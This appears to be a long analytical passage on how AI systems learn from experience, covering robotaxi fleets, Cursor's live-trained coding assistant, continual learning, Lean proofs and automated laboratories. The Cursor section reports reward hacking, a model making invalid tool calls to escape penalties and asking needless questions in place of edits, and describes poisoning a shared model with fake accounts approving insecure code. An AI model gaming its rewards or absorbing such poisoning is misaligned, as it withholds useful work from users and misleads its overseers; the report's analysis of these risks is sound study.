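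Tesla's 24 crashes come to about 12 per million miles. This rate isn't comparable to the 1.3 that IIHS calculated for Waymo, because the federal reports include minor bumps. In about 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by even one mile per hour. Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, have filed more than 2,700 crash reports between them since 2021. If all of those had involved driverless Waymos, Waymo's rate would be about 10 per million miles. With so few crashes, Tesla's true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 18, so we can't tell from the raw counts which company's cars crash more often.

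Serious crashes are even less informative. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about one crash with a serious injury every five million miles, so a robotaxi fleet that drove like an average person would probably have had none in two million miles.

The record of customers' cars doesn't settle whether the larger fleet drives better, because a person is supposed to prevent the software's mistakes. Motorhead counted 950 crashes in the first nine months of 2026 in which airbags deployed and Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly in use. Hill and Parkinson (2026) add in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from them.

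### Why the fleets are hard to compare

Waymo and Tesla differ in much more than the number of cars:

- Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla relies mainly on cameras.
- Waymo's cars stay on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, a limitation that Quartz (2026) also raises about its safety figures. Tesla's customers use their system almost anywhere.
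- Both companies simulate driving, but outsiders don't know how much of each system's ability comes from simulation.
- Both can get help from people in remote offices. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, and in four of them the car had first stopped or been unable to continue. None of the Waymo and Zoox reports describes remote driving at the time of a crash, though remote staff can still advise those cars.
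- Waymo has run driverless cars for years, while Tesla's had been without safety monitors for about eight months by the end of September.

The two companies differ in too many ways for anyone to calculate from them how much a million extra cars help. But the comparison is enough to reject the claim that fleet size decides capability. Waymo built a large driverless service with a few thousand cars, while Tesla, with millions of customer cars, had not built one of similar scale. Data from customers may have helped Tesla a great deal, but evidently not enough to make up for the other differences between the companies.

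Tesla could measure the effect of fleet size alone by training the same model on clips from 1%, 10% and all of its cars, with compute adjusted to suit each dataset, and testing each version on roads that supplied no data. Repeating the runs with the same total number of clips each time would show how much of any improvement comes from more varied clips rather than from more of them.

### The case for millions of cars

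A defender of Tesla's approach could reply that Waymo has solved an easier problem. Careful maps and expensive sensors can replace experience in 15 metropolitan areas, but the aim is a car that can drive anywhere. Tesla's customers already drive through snow, on farm tracks and past road signs that no Waymo has encountered.

The argument for a larger fleet is strongest for rare events, because more cars encounter them sooner. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need nearly 50 years to collect 100 examples of a situation that arises once in 100 million miles, while a million customer cars that each drove 30 miles a day would need 11 months. Tesla's cars can also record what owners do each time they take over, which gives the company free corrections of the kind DAgger uses.

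This is a good reason to expect a large fleet to help eventually, especially outside the cities that Waymo has prepared. But the benefit depends on what triggers a car to save a clip. A car that doesn't recognise a strange situation may never save the clip, and an owner may take over out of nervousness when the software was about to do the right thing.

Ordinary drivers supply bad examples too. In October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence was three videos, and the agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the software may have learned from people who speed, and more recordings of the same people would not correct that.

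A smaller company may be able to get data on rare events without a customer fleet. *OpenLongTail* (2026) converts ordinary single-camera videos into synthetic recordings from several cameras. These recordings made driving models more robust to unusual events in simulation. The videos helped most when they resembled the situations in the test, so someone still has to find relevant videos.

Waymo is also expanding its fleet, and plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). If each vehicle drives as far as its current ones do, the fleet would still need almost ten years to collect 100 examples of a situation that occurs once every 100 million miles, so Tesla would keep its advantage for events that rare.

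## A coding assistant retrained on its users' reactions

Mistakes in code are usually easier to undo than mistakes on the road, since a programmer who dislikes a change can delete it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has taken advantage of this by retraining its AI assistant on how users respond to the assistant's work.

The assistant, Composer, is a language model that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. The user's editor is an actuator, because the model changes code through it, and a sensor, because it records what the user does next. The same weights serve all users, so the model can learn from what happens in a very large number of editors.

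### From a user's reaction to new weights

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a model that suggests the next piece of code as someone types. The reward depended on whether the user accepted or rejected the suggestion. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), Tab received more than 400 million requests a day.

RLinf, which makes software for reinforcement learning, also tried a small version of the idea. It trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 3,000 Python examples, and the model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly higher than a model with 32 billion weights scored. However, another AI model rated the suggestions in both training and the final test. Some of the gain may come from learning to write what that model rates highly, and the experiment shows little about how well training on real users' reactions would work.

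For Composer, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe this cycle:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how all the weights should change, and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
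5. If the results are good, users receive the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours. The speed matters because the rewards should be based on the behaviour of the version being trained. Older records contain mistakes that the model may no longer make, and continuing to train on them can make it overcorrect.

Composer gets most of its training from simulated programming tasks, where it works on a copy of a project. Jackson and colleagues say the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A real user might describe a problem vaguely, change their mind halfway, or reject a correct solution because it is too long. Their point is a narrower version of Reed's argument that some information about what people want doesn't exist until they respond to something.

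But real users also have a disadvantage as a source of rewards. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task several times, and the training system can compare the attempts. A real user normally makes a request once and reacts to one answer. A bad reaction may mean that the answer was poor or that the task was too hard for any available model. Jackson and colleagues found that the live signal was noisy and that training needed large batches of interactions to make progress.

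### Two more edits kept in every hundred

Cursor measured the benefit of live training with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Users of the live-trained Composer 1.5 kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The delay before a response also fell by 10.3%.

Cursor did not publish the original rates, the number of users or the margin of error. If users had previously kept 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82, whether the 2.28% is a relative change or a change in percentage points. The improvement is small but useful for a product with many users.

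Improvements of this size would be hard to detect without pooling many users' reactions. If the acceptance rate rises from 80% to 82%, a company needs roughly 6,000 edits from each version to detect the change reliably. A programmer who accepts or rejects 20 edits a day would need more than a year and a half to supply the 12,000 reactions. Ten thousand such programmers would supply them in less than two hours.

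Composer's training on simulated tasks had much larger effects. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with about a trillion weights, trained it further on a large dataset of mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on three benchmarks. Cursor ran all the tests.

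| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's engineers. The typical request is only 390 characters long, but a typical solution changes 181 lines of code. Composer 2's 25-point gain over Kimi K2.5 may partly reflect how closely its training tasks resembled Cursor's product. Kimi's developers reported a score of 73.0 for their model on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would almost eliminate Composer 2's advantage on that benchmark.

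We can't directly compare 25 points on a benchmark with two more kept edits per hundred. Most requests may be easy, in which case even a much better programmer would raise the share of kept edits only slightly. The live training also started from a model that had already practised on simulated tasks, so the easiest improvements had probably been made. Still, further pretraining and simulation seem to have provided most of Composer's skill, while live training made smaller adjustments to suit its users.

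For a proper comparison, Cursor could test Composer 2 against Composer 1.5 on real users, and run CursorBench before and after a month of live training. It could also train a model once on all the interactions from that month. If that model did as well as the one updated every five hours, any improvement would have come from the users' reactions rather than the rapid updates.

### Broken commands and needless questions

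A model can also learn to earn rewards through behaviour the designers didn't want, which is called reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report two examples from Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the commands through which the model reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a success earned a reward of 1, a failure earned −1, and the model succeeded at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt would earn an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid call would bring no penalty. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures, so in this example each would earn −1, less than the average for a real attempt.

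In the other example, the model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and asking a question could avoid a penalty. This was harder to fix because programmers do want questions when a request is ambiguous. Nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking too many, and the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

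This behaviour can look like progress. Suppose users make 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and keep 95% of the edits for easy requests and 50% for hard ones. If the model attempts everything, users keep 77 of its 100 edits. If it responds to every hard request with a question instead, they keep 57 of 60. The share of edits they keep rises from 77% to 95%, but they get 20 fewer useful edits. Counting dissatisfied messages would reveal some of this, but not if users simply answered the questions.

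Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but also harder to sustain, because real users object when they don't get what they need. This is true of problems that users notice quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year can earn as much reward as sound code. In both of Cursor's examples, engineers had to change how the system calculated rewards, because more user reactions scored the old way would have kept reinforcing the wrong behaviour.

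Simulated training has similar problems. While training Composer 2, Cursor found that the model started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only its terminal tool. The company sometimes added rewards to correct such habits.

### Learning without losing old skills

A programmer who corrects Composer in the morning may be using an updated model by the afternoon, but the correction was a tiny part of the billions of tokens used for the update, so the model may well make the same mistake again. Full continual learning would require the model to retain specific lessons like this one for years.

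The most reliable protection against forgetting is to replay old examples in each new round of training. Liu, Lu and colleagues (*In-Cell Learning*, 2026) taught language models new material in a series of updates. After five further updates, a model trained without replay retained only 19.3% of what it had learned in the first one, while a model trained with replay retained 84.8%.

Even with replay, updating a model in sequence worked less well than training it on everything at once. A model trained on all 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them. Models that learned the same facts in sequence recalled 31.0% with replay and roughly 12% without it. The models also became worse at learning. In one series of six updates with replay, recall of new material immediately after training fell from 76% for the first update to 38% for the last. A company that can store all its data may therefore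 get better results by periodically training a static model on everything than by updating one continually.

Larger models may be easier to protect from forgetting when they are retrained. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) tested a method that uses a few old examples to limit this forgetting. The method prevented 47% of it in a model with 0.6 billion weights and 69% in one with 4 billion. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, so we don't know whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

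Average scores can hide a lot of forgetting. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating driving software, an update changed the outcome in 26 to 29% of scenarios unrelated to the new training, while the overall success rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. If an update fixes 13 scenarios in a hundred and breaks 14 others, the average falls by one point, but a user who relied on the 14 would notice a much bigger change. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) tracked questions that a model had previously answered correctly and also found losses that average accuracy concealed.

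Frequent releases make small losses more dangerous. If each new version of an assistant lost 0.1% of its old abilities, no single test would be likely to detect it. After 100 releases, or about three weeks at one every five hours, the assistant would have lost nearly 10%. Engineers can catch this by comparing each version with a much older one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

A record of past fixes also helps. *ESCROW* (2026) tested this on four successive batches of 210 cases, each drawn from 15 days of feedback on a deployed business agent. Without the record, the agent's success rate on old cases fell from 86% to 70% over four rounds of updates, because later changes brought back problems that earlier ones had solved. With the record, it stayed near 84%, and the agent handled new cases about equally well.

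Some companies can't keep old data for replay because there is too much of it or their rules forbid it. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested an alternative at Bosch on a model that predicts when machines need maintenance. They wanted the model to keep learning from new measurements. Their method tries to recover the old examples from the model's weights.

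The method relies on a theoretical result about certain networks. After enough training, their weights *θ* are approximately a weighted sum of gradients, with one gradient for each important training example *x*ᵢ:

*θ* ≈ Σ *λ*ᵢ ∇*Φ*(*θ*; *x*ᵢ).

Here *Φ* is the network's output and *λ*ᵢ measures how much example *i* contributed. The method starts with random noise in place of the examples and adjusts it until the two sides match as closely as possible. The result should resemble the old data, and the model then trains on it together with the new data.

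Janetzky and colleagues report large improvements on public image collections, data from a high-volume machining process at Bosch, and a stream of data from Bosch's machines. This is useful evidence from a real factory, but the method only slows forgetting. In an earlier version of the paper, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) explain that the theory excludes networks with some common components, such as bias terms (constants added inside the network), so it may be difficult to apply to large language models. The method also shows that a network's weights can reveal its training data, which is a problem if a company deleted that data for privacy reasons.

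### Users who disagree and users who attack

Patel forecasts AI workers that merge what they learn in different jobs, which assumes that many separately trained sets of weights can be combined. Cursor avoids having to combine weights by pooling its users' interactions and training one model on them, but that model then has to serve people who want different things.

Suppose 70% of companies like explanatory comments in their code and 30% delete them. If the model can't tell which kind of company it is working for, it does best by always adding comments, which suits 70%. If each project contains a note about its preferences, one model can satisfy nearly everyone by reading the note. *RADE* (2026) recommends storing recent facts and users' preferences outside the weights for another reason, so that people can correct or delete them without retraining.

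Notes may not be enough when an organisation's work differs greatly from everyone else's. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Separate versions would bring back the merging problem, because a lesson learned in one would not automatically reach the others. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, describes the same trade-off. Shared weights let a skill help in many places but allow new lessons to interfere with old ones. Separate modules prevent this interference but need more storage and a system for choosing between them.

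Users could also deliberately teach a shared model something harmful. An attacker with a few hundred fake accounts would have little influence on common tasks, because millions of genuine reactions would outweigh the fake ones. Rare tasks are more vulnerable. If only 50 genuine users ask about an obscure software library in a given period, 200 fake accounts that approve only insecure code for it would supply 80% of the reactions. Limiting each account's influence would not help much, because the fake accounts would still outnumber the real ones.

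Further training on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. AI Engineer's *continual learning* describes a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which two language models became more likely to give harmful responses after such training. Those models are old, and each received only one round of further training, so the study doesn't show that the damage would accumulate. Still, a company that updates its model several times a day has good reason to test each update for harmful responses as well as programming ability.

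### A model that edits itself, and what the leading labs do

A model might avoid some of these problems by making small, deliberate changes to its own weights. In a November 2026 experiment by Fan and colleagues, one model gained 6.6 percentage points this way. It could examine its internal calculations and test its edits, but the software prevented it from using ordinary training.

The model mostly learned to finish its answers. Before one of the editing sessions, 80.5% of its answers to practice problems ran out of tokens, but 96% of the answers it completed were correct. The most successful edit changed a single setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers ran out of tokens afterward. This is a real improvement that adds no computation to later answers, but it is closer to correcting a bad habit than to learning a new kind of work.

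The process was also unreliable. In five of the first eight sessions in which the software checked an edit on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can keep building on its own changes. Smaller models did much worse. One with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

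As of early December 2026, no leading lab appears to update a general-purpose model every few hours from its users' reactions. Labs may use conversations to train later versions, and one could be running a faster process without announcing it. But a general chatbot gives them a much poorer signal than a code editor. A programmer's decision to keep an edit is some evidence of its quality, while a person who asks for medical advice may never report whether it worked, and may prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one.

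Frequent updates also make testing difficult. Liu and colleagues argue that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, rather than the computing required, because benchmark results and security reviews apply only to the version tested. A new version every five hours would leave no time for a review that takes weeks.

Their own method makes updates easier to reverse. Many released models store each weight as one of only 16 values, so a range of more precise numbers rounds to the same stored value. If the neighbouring values are 0.1 and 0.2, for example, a weight stored as 0.2 could move down to 0.16 and still round to 0.2. The method keeps changes to each weight within this range. Engineers can then remove an update and recover exactly the version they tested. But the updated model still behaves differently from that version, so the old tests don't show whether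 it is safe.

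## Proof checkers and automated laboratories as sources of experience

A programmer who keeps one of Composer's edits may have overlooked a mistake in it, so users' reactions are only a rough guide to quality. In mathematics, a computer program can check every step of a proof. A model can therefore practise proofs without users, cameras or robots, so mathematics is a good test of whether experience has to come from the physical world. The obvious comparison is with automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that a model designs.

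### How a program marks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel is a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results.

Suppose a model is using the proof checker Lean to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It starts from *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and has to show that *m* + *n* is twice a whole number. If it writes *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*), Lean accepts the step and the proof is finished. If it writes *m* + *n* = 2*ab*, Lean reports an error and the model can try again. The attempt is an action and Lean's response is an observation, so the exchange counts as experience even though it takes place entirely inside a computer.

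A model that rarely succeeds can still collect useful examples if it tries often enough. If each attempt at a theorem has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one proof. Training on that proof makes the model more likely to find similar ones, and it can move on to harder theorems.

This works only because Lean is reliable. Suppose a less accurate judge accepted 5% of wrong proofs. Out of 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate, it would accept about 10 correct proofs and 50 wrong ones, so five-sixths of the training examples would contain mistakes. Harder problems require a more accurate judge because fewer of the attempts are correct.

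A model practicing with the proof checker Lean chooses which proofs to attempt, but the results add no information about the world. The rules of logic already determine whether a proof is valid, so a large enough computer could work out the result of any check. In this respect, a proof checker turns added compute into training data.

### AlphaProof's hundred million proofs

AlphaProof (Google DeepMind, 2024) combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. According to Silver and Sutton, it generated 100 million proofs, a thousand for every human proof it started from.

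It also needed a huge supply of problems to practise on. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe the process roughly as follows:

1. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million Lean statements.
2. A central program assigned the statements to many copies of AlphaProof. It favoured statements that the copies had never solved or solved only sometimes.
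3. Each copy tried to prove or disprove its statement.
4. The system trained on the successful attempts, and the copies continued with the new weights.

The translations didn't have to be accurate. If a translation left out a condition and stated that every odd number above 1 is prime, AlphaProof could still earn a reward by disproving it with the number 9.

For a very hard competition problem, AlphaProof generated variants, such as simpler versions, and trained on them for up to several days before solving the original. Its weights therefore changed while it worked on a single problem, as well as during general training. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry program, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

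AlphaProof's general training took tens of thousands of TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Even 10,000 TPU-days would take 27 years on one chip, so in practice AlphaProof needed many machines. But each machine could have computed anything the others observed, so using many only added compute.

People supplied AlphaProof's first 100,000 proofs. They also supplied the definitions and theorems it used, through Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers maintain. Mathlib covered too little competition geometry, so Google needed AlphaGeometry 2.

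Other provers soon did better on competition problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult contest for university students.

### From competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude, his employer's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day, but Lean's users certified it as correct the next day.

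A proof checker confirms only that a proof matches the statement in the file. A mistranslated statement was harmless in AlphaProof's training, but here it could have meant that Alpöge had proved something else. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore covers four points:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the proof without errors.
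- Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

One of those checkers processed the whole proof in about 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Formal checking can take much more computation. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, describes an earlier Lean project that confirmed the hypothesis only up to a certain height. Building that project's library took more than 240,000 hours of processor time, or 27 years on a single processor.

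Lean also played a large part in work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reported that OpenAI had announced a solution to the famous problem about them and had formulated its results fully in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, had Lean proofs of three results but held back a fourth because the check had not finished.

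FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI with definite answers that software can check, gives a broader measure of progress. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at the benchmark's launch in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI revised the problems in between, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain much of such a large rise.

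### What these results say about training

AI didn't need a network of sensors to make these gains in mathematics, because sensors can't detect any fact about prime numbers that a computer can't derive. This is strong evidence that, in at least some subjects, AI can get far beyond its human training data without many machines in the physical world.

Human text alone was not enough for AlphaProof, which got most of its proofs from practice. We know much less about the newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits progress in "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but doesn't say how much of the reinforcement learning used Lean. 快科技's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) adds that pretraining took more than 100,000 processors. Larger models, better human data and more practice could all have contributed. The certification of the Riemann proof covers only the proof, so it doesn't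 help explain how Claude was able to find it.

People also contributed during the work. In Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Solving an open problem doesn't always require a new idea. Chen and Jiang describe Aletheia, a Google agent that worked through about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. It found apparently new solutions to four, and found that nine others had already been solved in papers the list's compiler had missed. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer benchmark that reduces the risk of including solved problems by using 68 significant Erdős problems, chosen by the same compiler, that were open as of August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one in the Lean proof checker within a fixed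 budget. To measure what practice with a checker adds, a company could train one copy of a model on Lean for its last month of training and another on more human text, with the same compute, and then give both copies this test.

### GPT-5 and 36,000 protein mixtures

The rules of logic don't determine how much protein a mixture of chemicals will produce. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find cheaper mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. Each mixture contains DNA that encodes the protein, a lysate (the machinery from broken-open bacteria), and ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids.

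Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, chose a protein that glows green, so that a machine could measure the output by its brightness. Each round worked like this:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures each, and four copies of every mixture.
2. Software rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out.
3. The robots combined the ingredients and usually left them for 20 hours.
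4. A machine measured the brightness, and the laboratory sent the results to GPT-5 as a file.
5. GPT-5 wrote notes on the results and designed the next plates.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no examples or earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and lysate, web access, a computer, and a rival team's paper |
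| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A marking scheme, written by experts, for selecting designs |

The project took six months and tested about 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the rival team's recipe. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

The cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, but part of that saving came from decisions GPT-5 didn't make. Ginkgo's standard protocol used less lysate and DNA in every mixture than the rival recipe, and these two ingredients account for more than 90% of that recipe's cost. The ingredients GPT-5 could vary contributed only about $65 of the roughly $390 saved per litre. GPT-5 probably contributed more to the yield, since its mixtures made more protein with less lysate, but people had also improved the lysate.

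Performance jumped in round 3, when people changed the DNA and lysate and also gave GPT-5 new tools and the rival paper, so we can't tell how much each change helped. The team could have run the round once with only the new materials and once with only the new tools. A third version, with an ordinary search program choosing the mixtures, would show how much GPT-5's knowledge of chemistry contributed.

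### What GPT-5 could not have worked out

GPT-5 could work out a lot without experiments. Before it saw the rival paper, it had suggested several ingredients that made the rival recipe cheap. It was worse at predicting the right amounts and combinations. In round 5, mixtures with a moderate amount of potassium phosphate did well, while those with a lot made almost no protein. A cheap substitute could partly replace one of RNA's building blocks, but similar substitutes for two others failed.

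Judgement alone seems to have been a poor guide. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs in advance. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs.

GPT-5's conclusions from the data are less certain than the measurements. Mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, produced a median of 0.253 grams per litre in round 5, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures contained spermidine, and may have added it mostly to mixtures that would have produced more anyway. Testing whether spermidine made the difference would require the robots to make the same mixtures with and without it. Smith and colleagues say that such conclusions need further experiments.

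GPT-5's weights apparently stayed the same throughout. It learned from result files in its context, so a copy without those files would have no information about the experiments. Smith and colleagues note that the nearly 150,000 measurements would be enough for reinforcement learning. A later static model could also train on them.

The measurements had their own weaknesses. At first, copies of the same mixture often gave results that differed by more than 40%. People diluted some ingredients so the robots could measure them out more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. The small wells on the plates also contain less oxygen than test tubes. The $422 mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the wells, so the robots' usual test poorly predicted how it would perform in a tube.

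The results may not extend to other proteins. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on 12 others, a standard laboratory test detected only six. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also says that people still had to improve the procedures and handle the chemicals.

The 20-hour wait would have allowed almost one round a day, but six rounds took six months. The robots had dozens of plates to process in each round, and people also had to buy ingredients, fix solutions that formed solid particles, and prepare better lysate. More robots would have shortened only some of this work.

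### A-Lab and its disputed materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes solid materials such as those used in batteries. Robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. The laboratory cost $2 million and has three robotic arms and eight furnaces, according to Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) says A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person.

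Computers had already predicted hundreds of thousands of possible materials, but the predictions didn't show which ones a laboratory could make. In 2023, A-Lab's team reported that the automated laboratory had tried to make 58 of them and succeeded with 41 in 17 days, running 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined A-Lab's products and concluded that none was a new material. One difficulty was that an unfamiliar X-ray pattern can come from a new material or from a mixture of two known ones. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, reports that A-Lab's researchers later inspected the patterns by hand and found that 12% of the identifications were wrong. The researchers also replied that by "novel" they had meant missing from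 their databases, which were incomplete.

That reply makes the claim more accurate but much less impressive. A-Lab may still have learned something useful, because a recipe for a known material can be valuable and a failed attempt shows that the recipe doesn't work. Reasoning from the predictions alone could not have reliably replaced trying the recipes. But a system that mislabels its products can't identify which recipes worked.

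Such errors do the most damage when real discoveries are rare, as with the careless judge of proofs. If only 5 of 100 products are new materials and the software mistakes 12% of the others for new ones, it would report 5 real discoveries and about 11 false ones. Working faster would not improve that ratio, as with the false alarms from the cars' recording triggers.

A-Lab's original paper (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes a growing database of reactions observed in the lab's experiments, which the software used to help choose the next recipe. A-Lab could therefore learn from a failed experiment without changing a neural network's weights.

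### Laboratories in late 2026

Newer systems have better controls, though their tasks are still narrow. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that chose which samples to test in a search for the best way to make an organic dye. People set limits on the experiments, and software had to authorise any action that would change something in the laboratory. Chemists confirmed the agent's interpretations of the data and its judgements about which experiments had failed.

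The study also compared the agent with random choice by replaying stored results. The agent reached the best sample at about its seventh test, while a random order took 14.5 tests on average. That average implies about 28 samples, because the average position of a particular item in a random list of *n* is (*n* + 1)/2. With a limit of eight tests, the agent always found the best sample, while random choice would find it about 29% of the time. This is good evidence that the agent's way of choosing the next test saves work. But all the results already existed, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent could discover anything beyond them.

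In September, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a more ambitious system for studying brewer's yeast. It combines language models and automated reasoning with Eve, a robot built to search for drugs. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the system identifies biological questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. If its discoveries are confirmed, they would be stronger evidence than a cheaper recipe, because the system also identified the questions.

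### What a trial costs

The difference between Lean and a laboratory is easiest to see from a single trial:

| | Lean | GPT-5's protein laboratory | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often seconds for a short proof | About 20 hours, with thousands of mixtures in each round | 21 experiments a day |
| Main costs | Processors and electricity | Ingredients, plates, robots and staff | Powders, furnaces, robots and staff |
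| Likely errors | The formal statement may not mean what people intended | Copies vary, and wells differ from test tubes | Known materials can look like a new one |

Each well held 20 millionths of a litre, so its protein ingredients would cost about three cents at the rival recipe's price of $1,676 a litre. The plates, robots and staff cost extra, but testing a protein mixture is still among the cheapest physical experiments.

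*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) also contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and the search for better programs, where a system can generate huge numbers of candidates because checking each one costs almost nothing. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer, so a system has to choose them carefully and learn from a few noisy results.

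Board games are like mathematics in this respect, and so is software with an exact specification. Most software has only tests, which can miss mistakes and can't show whether users will like the result. Chemistry, biology and materials science are closer to the laboratories. Engineering is somewhere in between, because engineers can use a simulator to reject many bad designs before building anything, but only if it represents the important physics. Weather forecasting is unusual because existing sensors already collect the data needed to check every forecast, at almost no extra cost, but a forecast for next month can't be checked until then.

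Business decisions are even harder to practise than chemistry. If Reed is right that some of the data doesn't exist until a company makes an offer, no checker can score the offer in advance. A chemist can also mix the same ingredients again, but a customer who has rejected one price may react differently to the next.

Progress in a subject where answers are easy to check doesn't necessarily carry over to other subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. But the gap was small, and the companies may just have had different priorities.

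Parts of mathematics also lack a quick check. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition is worth having. Chen and Jiang point out that even people struggle to judge whether a new concept is original or a clever recombination of old ones. Mathematicians often learn whether a concept is worthwhile only after years of trying to use it.

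## Teams of AI agents that share findings as text

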